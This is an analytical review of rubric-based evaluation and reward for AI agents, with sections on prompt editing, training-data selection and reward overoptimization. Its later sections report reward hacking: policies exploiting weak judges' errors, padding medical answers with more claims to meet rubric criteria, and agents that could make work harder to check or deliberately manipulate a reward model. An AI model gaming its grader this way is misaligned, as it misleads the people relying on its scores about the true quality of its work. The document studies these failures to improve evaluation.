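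Deng and colleagues object that a similar query may have different requirements. Their example is a request for a hotel room for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The most similar past query might be for a family hotel at up to $300 per night, but its rubric would apply the wrong limit and omit fees. A better precedent is a restaurant booking whose rubric required the total to include an 18% service charge, because both requests need a total that includes every charge that applies.

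Their system, RubricDuo, organises past rubrics by requirement. A language model extracts what each old criterion checks, such as "restaurant service-fee rule". It then groups these specific concepts under shared ones, such as "budget compliance", and links each shared concept to the original criteria and queries. For a new query, the model selects the relevant shared concepts, looks at a few similar cases, and drafts a rubric. It then revises each criterion after reading old criteria linked to the same concept, whatever their topic. In the hotel case, it would add a check for fees after reading the criterion about the restaurant's service charge, but it would not copy the 18% figure.

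Deng and colleagues also tested whether old criteria help in a different domain, which is the nearest any of these studies comes to testing a new environment. They gave the systems only the RubricBench cases, which cover general tasks such as chat and coding, and asked for rubrics for HealthBench. The table shows how often the judge preferred the better answer:

| Source of the rubric | RubricBench | HealthBench, with health cases | HealthBench, with RubricBench cases only |
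|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 47.1% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| RubricRAG | 50.7% | 47.6% | 44.8% |
| RubricDuo | 53.3% | 52.0% | 47.9% |
| Human-written | 75.1% | 56.1% | |

RubricDuo improved on the query-only rubrics by 12 percentage points when it drew on health cases and by 6.5 points when it drew on cases from other fields, so slightly more than half the benefit remained. These figures are noisy. The query-only method uses no past cases, so its two HealthBench results should be the same, but they differ by 1.4 points. Still, the result suggests that human criteria keep some of their value on new subjects but lose a good deal of it.

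The evidence that shared concepts are responsible for the transfer is much weaker. When the researchers removed the concepts and instead searched for old criteria by wording and similarity of meaning, accuracy on RubricBench fell only from 53.3% to 53.0%, well within the variation between runs. Revising the draft one criterion at a time added 3.2 points. The concept-guided draft alone agreed with human rubrics better than every other method did, but its accuracy was about 50.2%, slightly below RubricRAG's, so Deng and colleagues' statement that it outperforms every other method is true only of agreement.

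Past cases may also help less as models improve. RubricDuo's lead over query-only rubrics was 9.5 points when Qwen3.5-flash wrote the rubrics, 6.3 with Qwen3.7-flash and 1.0 with Qwen3.8-flash. The newest model seems to come up with many of the useful criteria by itself, although the judge still scored about 19 points lower with its rubrics than with human-written ones.

A model can also learn to write better rubrics without keeping any old criteria. In *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight rubrics for the same query, produces an answer guided by each, and scores every answer with all the rubrics. A rubric gets a higher reward if its answer also scores well on the others, because an answer guided by a narrow rubric tends to satisfy only that rubric. This stage of training needs no human labels. The researchers report that the gains extend to fields outside the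 training data. In this case the skill of writing criteria transfers, so the result doesn't show whether a particular metric still works on a new task.

All these systems score single answers, but agent developers usually want to compare versions over months as tasks change. Query-specific rubrics suit this poorly. If one version scores 70% on criteria about hotels and the next scores 80% on criteria about phones, the difference may come entirely from the criteria. CriticGen's rubrics also depend on the answer, so even two attempts at the same task may be graded on different criteria. Shared metrics such as *Element Interaction Accuracy* make the comparison possible but are somewhat less precise.

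A developer could combine the two by keeping the shared metric fixed and having a model write a specific check under it for each task. Under "keeps to the user's budget", the check for the hotel would be that the two nights cost no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The judge would apply the specific check, and the developer would add up the results under the shared metric. RubricDuo's links between concepts and criteria would support this, though Deng and colleagues use them only to write rubrics, not to track scores.

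### Limiting where a metric applies

Whichever approach a developer takes, the judge needs some indication of where a criterion stops. The systems described so far use several devices for this, and researchers have tested some of them by adding or removing them:

| Device | Where it appears | Effect when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good and bad behaviour | AutoLibra | Removing them lowered coverage by up to 30% |
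| Training on cases where the rule doesn't apply | C3PO | Removing it raised unwanted change from 0.150 to 0.517 |
| Reasoning about relevance before answering | A prompted model in *RLVF* | Adding it halved unwanted change but also cut wanted change by 41% |
| Selecting old criteria by shared concept | RubricDuo | Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points |
| Stated conditions and boundaries | Feedback-to-Rubrics | No separate result; the scores are for whole rubrics |
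| A "not applicable" rating | AutoLibra | No test reported |

Zhu and colleagues measured coverage in the environments that the examples came from, so their result for examples may not hold in new ones. An example shows the judge what a definition means, but it also ties the definition to a particular environment. The goblin-kicking example under *Target Navigation Effectiveness* would still help in another dungeon game, but it would distract the judge on a shopping site. The lists of examples might therefore raise coverage in their original environments and lower it in others. Scoring a new environment with and without the lists would show whether this happens.

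Stated conditions are probably the easiest device to add. With a condition such as "applies only if the page has a menu or filter that affects the result", the judge first checks whether the metric applies, before rating anything. Developers can also read and correct a stated condition more easily than the limits implied by a list of examples.

The "not applicable" rating matters most when tasks vary, and the MiniHack scores give some reason to doubt that it worked there. Zhu and colleagues leave such ratings out of a metric's score, so metrics that apply to different numbers of attempts should have different denominators, and in Baba-Is-AI they appear to. In MiniHack, every published score is a multiple of one twelfth, even for metrics that concern only some of the tasks, which would fit a total of twelve attempts, three on each of four tasks. The paper doesn't give the counts, but this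 pattern would appear if the judge rarely used "not applicable", or if attempts with that rating counted as failures. The final agent scored 25% on handling giant rats, though the appendix describes it as good at fighting them. If only the three corridor attempts involved rats, the agent could have handled them well every time and still scored 25%, because three successes were divided by twelve attempts.

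## Using the metrics to improve an agent

If a metric shows that an agent often fails to sort its results, a developer can respond in three ways. The easiest is to rewrite the agent's prompt, the instructions it receives before each task, and see whether the sorting score goes up. A developer who can retrain the model can instead score a large collection of trajectories, keep the best ones and train the agent to imitate them. The third option is reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues used AutoLibra's metrics to revise prompts and select training data. They leave reinforcement learning to future work, so the evidence on that method comes from other researchers' rubrics.

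### Rewriting the prompt by hand

Zhu and colleagues published two experiments on Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks. In the 2025 version of their paper, two of the researchers edited the prompt of an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent played 6 of the 40 tasks three times each, and the researchers induced metrics from comments on these 18 trajectories. They then rewrote the prompt to raise the metric scores, and began a new round when at least one metric improved by more than 30%. They did this three times.

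The success rate rose, but the paper reports the rise in several ways:

| Where the figures appear | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results table | 33.3% | 40.0% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Main text | 25% | | | 55% |
| Appendix, all 40 tasks | 30% | 40% | 43% | 55% |
| Appendix, the 34 held-out tasks | 33% | 40% | 44% | 53% |

The best figure to use is the 19-point gain in the main table. That table matches the appendix's row for the held-out tasks, so the gain is probably for tasks that supplied no feedback. The 25% in the text matches neither row of the appendix.

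If every task counts equally, the appendix also implies that success on the six tasks that supplied feedback rose from about 11% to about 68%. Those tasks had more room to improve because they started lower, but the difference suggests that some of the new instructions suited the puzzles the researchers had watched.

The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. In the 2026 version, published at ICLR, Zhu and colleagues report a margin of 4.6 points for a different model on the same benchmark. If the GPT-4o scores are about as noisy, the rise from 40.0% to 44.4% could be due to chance, but the full 19-point rise is unlikely to be.

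### How much the editors already knew

The researchers used the metrics to choose their edits to the prompt. After the first set of trajectories, they decided that the agent couldn't make progress on anything else until it recognised what it had to reach to win. They added a worked example to the prompt, and the score on *Win Condition Recognition* rose from 35% to 55%. They chose later edits the same way, by picking metrics with low scores and writing instructions to improve them.

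But a metric only describes a failure, and somebody still has to work out how to fix it. The final prompt tells the agent to deal with the rule "wall is stop" before anything else, to push blocks upwards before pushing them sideways, and to remember that a block at the edge of the grid can only slide along the edge. One of the induced metrics mentions breaking "wall is stop", but the advice about pushing seems more likely to have come from people who had watched the agent fail and understood the puzzle.

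The researchers also changed what the agent sees. At first, the game described each object by its position relative to the player, such as "3 steps to the left and 2 steps up". In the last round, they switched to fixed coordinates because the agent kept losing its way. This change could have helped even without new advice, so it may explain part of the last round's gain, which was the largest of the three.

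Nobody tested how well the same people would have done without metrics. In the paper's pseudocode, the same person annotates the trajectories and edits the prompt, so the editors had probably already seen the failures themselves. A fair test would give a second pair of editors the same 18 trajectories and the same amount of time, but no metrics. A third pair could work from the raw comments. Until someone makes that comparison, much of the gain may have come from watching the agent carefully, which any conscientious developer does anyway. The metrics probably helped the editors choose which failure to fix first and check whether the fix had worked, but the experiment didn't measure how much they helped.

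The 2025 abstract goes further and calls the metrics "better prompt-engineering targets than the task success rate". But Zhu and colleagues compare the edited agent only with the original, not with one edited to raise its success rate. The 2026 abstract omits the comparison with the task success rate.

The pseudocode also casts some doubt on the text's claim that the editors ignored success. It keeps revising the prompt until the score from playing the game improves, regardless of the metric scores. If the researchers followed it literally, they selected prompts by success, though only on the six tasks. The held-out result would still be a real improvement, but weaker evidence that raising the metrics is enough to raise success.

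### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

In the 2026 version, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaces the human editors and rewrites its own prompt. People's only role is to comment on 18 trajectories, again from 6 of the 40 tasks, before each of three stages. Each trajectory takes them under five minutes, so the whole experiment needs at most four and a half hours of human work.

Within a stage, the agent plays each of the six tasks once. The model then receives the six trajectories with their ratings on the metrics, and writes a new prompt. This cycle repeats many times before people comment again. Zhu and colleagues report that success on all 40 tasks improved by 20%, although the prompts were written only to raise the metric scores. They don't say whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the starting rate. An agent that starts at about 50% would reach 70% in the first case and 60% in the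 second.

The agent's new skills match the metrics reasonably well. In the first stage, it learned to consider the edges of the map when forming rules, which Zhu and colleagues connect with a metric about recognising the map's constraints. Later, it learned to form win conditions consistently and to change which object it controlled. They say only that the metrics "probably" caused this. Their caution is appropriate because a model that reads its own failed attempts might have learned the same skills without the metrics.

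Success then dipped in the third stage, when the agent began to overthink. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the process brought continuous improvement. For the metrics, Zhu and colleagues track the highest score so far and the cumulative average. The highest score so far can never fall, and with noisy scores it tends to rise even when the agent isn't improving. Developers using this method should save every version of the prompt and choose between them by success on separate tasks, because the last version may not be the best.

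The automated experiment at least partly addresses the worry that human editors solved the puzzles themselves. Human knowledge could still enter through the comments, but the method is supposed to work that way. The experiment doesn't show that the metrics were necessary, because it didn't include a run in which Gemini rewrote the prompt after reading the same trajectories and raw comments without metrics. The closest comparison is Ryan and colleagues' airline experiment with AutoMetrics, where optimising on induced metrics and optimising on success gave similar results.

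Newer models also score higher on Baba-Is-AI. When Zhu and colleagues began their first experiment, GPT-4o led the benchmark's public leaderboard with about 33%. By the time they submitted the 2026 version, the best score was 56.7%, with a margin of 4.5 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was third with 50.8%. That rise of about 24 points in the best score is slightly larger than GPT-4o's gain from three rounds of hand editing. The 56.7% dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

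Prompts also can't give a model an ability it lacks. In MiniHack, the agent kept pushing boulders into corners even after the researchers showed it more than ten examples of the mistake. When that happens, the developer has to change the model itself.

### Selecting trajectories for training

In the 2025 version, Zhu and colleagues also used metrics to choose training data for a web agent, a technique called rejection fine-tuning. An agent produces many trajectories, a judge scores them, and the developer discards the weak ones and trains the model to reproduce the rest. The agent doesn't need to read the metrics, since it learns from examples of behaviour that scored well.

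Zhu and colleagues started with an existing agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and already fine-tuned on trajectories that a judge had selected for completing their goals. They improved it in three rounds, using tasks from NNetNav-live, a collection built from open-ended exploration of 20 live websites. In each round they collected comments on 18 trajectories, updated the metrics, and fine-tuned the agent on the 10% of trajectories with the highest total scores. They tested it on WebVoyager, whose tasks didn't overlap with the training tasks.

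| | Average metric score | WebVoyager success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 45.9% | 34.8% |
| Round 1 | 53.8% | 35.5% |
| Round 2 | 61.3% | 38.1% |
| Round 3 | 69.9% | 39.7% |

Success rose by 4.9 percentage points, about a seventh of its starting value. The average metric score rose by 24 points, almost five times as much. Some of that difference could be real progress that stops short of completing a task, since an agent may search better and get stuck less often yet still give the wrong answer. The agent may also have learned to produce trajectories that the judge scores highly without being better. The two columns don't distinguish between these explanations.

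For comparison, Zhu and colleagues selected trajectories with a judge that considered only whether the agent had reached its goal. They say this didn't significantly improve the metrics or the success rate, and conclude that the induced metrics are better targets. They give no figures for this baseline, so the size of any gain is unknown.

The comparison is also narrower than the conclusion suggests. One of the induced metrics is *Task Goal Achievement*, so the experiment compares goal completion plus several other qualities with goal completion alone. The starting agent had already learned from trajectories that a goal-completion judge selected, so more training on trajectories selected the same way may have taught it little. The baseline also used no human comments, whereas the metrics drew on comments about 54 trajectories. A useful control would rank the trajectories by goal completion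 and keep exactly the top 10%.

The results have no error bars. WebVoyager's full collection contains 643 tasks. If the researchers ran each task once per agent and the results were independent, chance alone could shift the difference between two agents by about 5 points in either direction. The steady rise over three rounds makes a real effect more likely, but the 4.9-point gain should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

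If "not applicable" counts as zero, selecting attempts by total score favours tasks to which many metrics apply, a bias that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss. For example, an attempt that gets +1 on all three applicable metrics totals 3, while one that gets +1 on five metrics and -1 on a sixth totals 4, so the attempt with a mistake ranks higher. Dividing by the number of applicable metrics would remove this bias, but it would then favour attempts that the judge could rate on only one or two.

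The 2026 version omits this experiment from its main text, although its appendix still lists the web metrics. In the conclusion, Zhu and colleagues say they explored only "non-parametric" methods of improving agents, which, unlike fine-tuning, don't change the model's weights. The related work section still describes the metrics as "useful for both evaluation and agent fine-tuning", but the only evidence for fine-tuning is the WebVoyager experiment in the 2025 version.

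### Turning a rubric into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every attempt, so a developer who wants to train on several criteria has to combine them. The usual way is a weighted average:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) uses this formula. It phrases warnings positively, so an answer earns points for avoiding the mistake. Suppose a rubric for the climbing-gear task gives 5 points for finding the right products, 3 for sorting them by price, and 4 for not ordering anything without permission. An agent that finds the products, forgets to sort them, and orders nothing earns 9 of the 12 points, a reward of 0.75.

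Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, treat mistakes as penalties. The criterion about ordering would have a weight of -4, and the agent would lose 4 points if it placed an order. Avoiding the mistake earns nothing. With at least one positive weight in the rubric, the score is

score = (positive weights earned - penalties incurred) ÷ total positive weight

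and any result below 0 becomes 0. The same attempt now scores 5/8, or 0.625. The table compares the two conventions for several attempts:

| What the agent does | Avoidance earns points | Mistakes cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the products, orders nothing | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Finds the products, places an order | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Does nothing at all | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0 |
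| Only places an order | 0 | -4/8, raised to 0 |

The first three rows matter less for training than they seem to. Many algorithms, including the one Gunjal and colleagues use, compare several attempts at the same task. They subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. When no attempt has a negative total, this makes the two conventions equivalent, because one reward is a scaled and shifted copy of the other.

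The last row is different because the second convention raises negative scores to 0. An agent that has failed at everything else is then not penalised for placing an unauthorised order, so training would give it no reason to prefer doing nothing. A developer who uses penalties for training should therefore let the score go below zero.

Both conventions also let an agent offset a serious mistake with good work elsewhere. In the table, finding the products and placing an unauthorised order always scores higher than doing nothing. Adjusting the weights could fix this, but adding another positive criterion could undo the fix. If that is unacceptable, it would be safer to give any attempt with an unauthorised order the lowest possible reward.

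Autorubric lets a judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess, and the developer can choose to leave that criterion out of the score. If the agent in the example stopped before showing its results in any order, and the judge marked the sorting criterion as impossible to assess, the score would rise from 5/8 to 5/5. An agent trained on this score could gain by making its work harder to check. Counting the criterion as a failure avoids this, but lowers the agent's score even when the criterion doesn't apply. AutoLibra's "not applicable" rating would raise the same problem if someone used its metrics as a reward.

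### Results from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric that another model wrote for each question with the help of a reference answer. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score worked better than taking a weighted average of scores for the individual criteria. Compared with using a judge that simply rated answers on a numerical scale, the best version improved results by around 30% in relative terms on HealthBench and about 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

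The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is more persuasive because those questions have correct answers that don't depend on a judge's opinion. HealthBench uses a model to check answers against physicians' criteria, so its scoring closely resembles the training reward.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks instructions into checklists. For a request such as "write a three-paragraph summary without jargon", the checklist would have separate items for the number of paragraphs and the jargon. A language model judges each item, and small programs check items that code can verify, such as a word count. The researchers used the combined scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This was the only method they compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks, including gains of 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on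 InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The largest of these three gains was on a test that resembles the training, since InFoBench also splits instructions into yes-or-no questions.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) is closer to metric induction, because it derives its criteria from human choices. It applies Xie and colleagues' generate-and-check approach to pairs of images and merges the rubrics that pass the check into a single rubric. During training, an image generator makes two pictures for the same request, and a judge whose weights don't change uses the rubric to pick the better one. The winner receives a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one.

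This raised the generator's score on GenEval from 0.66 to 0.80 and on DPG-Bench from 83.84 to 85.76. GenEval is good evidence because it is independent of the rubric. It uses object-detection software to check whether a picture contains the requested things in the right number and colour. However, the method discards much of the information a rubric provides. The better of two bad pictures gets the same reward as the better of two good ones, and the reward doesn't show which criterion decided the comparison.

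Rao and Callison-Burch also report a reinforcement learning run in which the validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They used the same data to choose the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) and to report its score. The highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated a little by luck, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

Another of their tests shows how much a rubric score depends on the judge. Using the same expert-written criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave research reports by OpenAI's Deep Research system an average of 0.620, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 0.771. Swapping judges made nearly four times as much difference as the training run. Scores from the same judge can still be compared, but a rubric score means little without the name of the judge that produced it.

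None of these four projects trained an agent on metrics induced from people's comments. Three trained models to write single answers, or used rubrics that a model wrote for each question, and the fourth trained an image generator. Training an agent on a long trajectory also requires deciding which steps deserve the reward. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* spreads the reward evenly over all the steps that produce an image. Doing this for the climbing-gear agent would discourage its correct search along with its failure to sort. Zhu and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps. Their aspects would be a natural starting point because each one already links a judgement to a particular behaviour.

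### Why task success is stronger evidence

In all the AutoLibra experiments, both the metric scores and the success rate went up. The rise in success is more convincing, mainly because the metric scores were the target. If a developer trains an agent to imitate the trajectories that a judge rates highest, the same judge will probably rate the new agent higher, even if its ratings are flawed, for example because they favor long explanations. The judge's mistakes affect both the training and the test, so they can't be detected from the score.

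An agent's score on a metric can improve much more than its performance on the task. In Baba-Is-AI, the score for *Win Condition Recognition* rose from 35% to 87.5% in the first two rounds of hand editing, while success on the held-out tasks rose only from 33% to 44%. By then, the prompt contained worked examples that began by stating the win condition. An agent that follows these examples gives the judge a clear sign that it has recognised the goal, whether or not it can reach it. The agent may well have understood the game better too.

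The held-out result in Baba-Is-AI is the firmest evidence that AutoLibra's procedure can improve an agent, because the game decides success by a fixed rule, however confident the reasoning in the transcript sounds. WebVoyager's success rate is less independent, since the benchmark normally uses a language model to decide whether a task is complete. This judge answers a different question from the first judge, but it could share some of the same weaknesses.

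Even so, a higher success rate is evidence that the changes helped as a whole, not that any single metric did. It also might not reflect some improvements, such as the agent learning to ask before spending the user's money.

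## What happens to a metric when a policy is trained on it

In AutoLibra's web experiment, the agent gained 24 points on its induced metrics but only 4.9 points in task success. Goodhart's law predicts gaps like this. Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave the law its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Keith Hoskin had given it its modern form in 1996, and Donald Campbell and Charles Goodhart had published many of the main ideas by 1975. An induced metric may grade an agent accurately until someone optimises the agent against it. Training then favours attempts that the judge overrates, and it produces new behaviour that the metric hasn't been checked on.

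To study this, researchers track two scores. The training score is what the policy (the model in training) learns to raise. The reference score is a separate measure of quality that isn't used in training. A training score that keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls is the usual sign of reward hacking.

### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the two scores diverge in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the reference score instead. The researchers had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of its choices to train smaller reward models, which supplied the training score. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy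 writes n answers and the one the smaller model scores highest is kept.

They measured how far each method had moved the policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and its unit is the nat. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, the reference score R followed these curves:

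best-of-n: R(d) = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α - β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the effect that eventually reverses them. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting policy's score at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The training score keeps rising, so a policy can end up worse than it began while its training score is at its highest.

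Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning gives an infinite slope at the start, so it probably doesn't hold there.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small reward model picked as n grew:

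| n | Answer picked | Training score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | -0.19 | -0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | -0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer early but later replaced it with answers that the small model overrated. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages. The reference model also made a mistake by ranking the pothole above the sponge.

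Gao and colleagues discuss several causes. The simplest is noise. If the training score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, an answer that scores x points above average is, on average, better than average by

x × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in the training score is real. Noise like this could explain much of the gap in the WebVoyager results, but it can't make the reference score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores them higher even when they are far too long. A feature can also accompany quality without causing it, so adding more of it doesn't improve the output. Finally, a capable policy could manipulate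 its reward model deliberately, but Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warn that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

Larger reward models delayed the decline, and a larger policy did not overoptimise more. More comparisons also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments yielded no explicit law for the effect of data size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found a decline, measured against GPT-4's choices, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too, and correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline.

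### How far each method moves the policy

Zhu and colleagues don't report a KL divergence for their web agent, but their selection rule limits it. They kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest total scores. Each kept trajectory is ten times as common in the selected set as in the original pool, so the selected data have a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the pool. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of ln n - (n - 1)/n, which reaches the same value when n is about 26. Part of the shift may be in the mix of tasks rather than in the agent's behaviour, because total scores favour tasks to which many metrics apply.

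Three rounds of this could move the data further. If each round selected from the newest agent's own attempts, and each new agent reproduced the selection perfectly, the total shift would still be at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for twice as long would about quadruple it. A penalty limited the divergence, but its effect on the reference score was much like that of stopping early.

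Reinforcement learning needs more nats of KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve a policy and to make it worse. These distances therefore don't directly measure how much a policy has degraded, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Still, AutoLibra's fine-tuning experiment optimized against its metrics only to a limited extent, so its rising success rate is weak evidence about what a long reinforcement learning run would do.

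### A weak judge and a strong one

A rubric replaces the reward model's single number with criteria that people can read, but a language model still has to decide whether an answer meets them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tested how well this grading holds up under training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met.

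They ran the training with two judges, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the strong GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini is a common choice because it is cheap, while GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run. The reference score came from a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its score and the training judge's came from the judging.

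Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 questions in each field and looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The results were:

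| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, the training score kept rising until almost the end of training. The reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Policy size again made little difference to exploitation, which rose about 25 points from a similar start in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

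The levels in the table are harder to interpret than the trends. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, while the base model's answers met only about 29% of the rubrics by weight, so roughly three in ten of the judge's credits were already wrong. The same calculation gives about 16% for the strong judge, within the range that Mahmoud and colleagues observed throughout training with that judge. The strong judge's exploitation rate may therefore reflect ordinary judging errors, with little sign that the policy had learned to exploit them.

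The weak judge's rise also calls for caution, because once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, a larger share of its new credits will be mistakes even if the number of mistakes per checkpoint stays the same. The divergence between the two scores is stronger evidence of hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using GPT-4.1 to grade the responses against physicians' criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. By these figures it lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. The other policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the policy on this benchmark, and the harm came from training for too long.

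The panel is a stronger reference, but it can still be wrong. On medical and scientific answers that experts had graded, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored about 80 and the weak one about 75. By this test the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Each combination of policy, judge and field also had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the contrast.

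### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each failure, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below show how the same errors might look with a shopping agent:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The agent should sort by price and hide sold-out items. It only sorts, and the judge gives full credit. |
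| The judge infers something that the answer never states | 34.6% | The agent should say whether the total includes delivery. It gives a total, and the judge assumes that delivery is in it. |
| The answer is about the right subject but makes a different claim | 29.4% | The agent should report the return period for sale items. It describes the shop's general returns policy. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a basic difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the blind spots of one model. This is plausible, although the same two models diagnosed and sorted every failure, which would make the results look more uniform.

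Several of AutoLibra's metrics are open to the first error because they combine conditions. *Interaction with Immovable Obstacles*, for instance, requires an agent to recognise fixed objects and to avoid them. An agent could learn to announce that a wall is fixed and then walk into it, and a lenient judge might still give that attempt +1.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no other judge. They put a question's rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

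self-internalisation gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric - average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative because answers written to satisfy a rubric are less probable when the policy can't see the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would give with it.

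With the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened again. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. For the three sizes of policy trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13 points of reference score on a 100-point scale, compared with up to 1.81 for stopping at the highest training score. The signal works, but it would have prevented only a small loss in these runs.

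The policy wrote far better answers with the rubric in its prompt than it ever learned to write without it. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of this advantage probably comes from rubrics that contain the facts a good answer needs. An induced metric such as *Navigation Accuracy* describes how an agent should behave but doesn't contain the answer, so putting it in the prompt would probably help less. The gap between scores with and without the rubric also measures progress towards the rubric as the policy understands it, so it can't show that the rubric is missing something.

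### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a problem in the medical run with the strong judge. They compared the final policy's answers with the base model's on 500 questions. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

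| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better judge would not have fixed this, because the trained policy really did meet more of the criteria. Most of the weight (90.2%) was on criteria that required something to be present in the answer, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Another 8.6% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

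The policy raised its score by writing more. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how well an answer met the presence criteria. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was more likely to be false.

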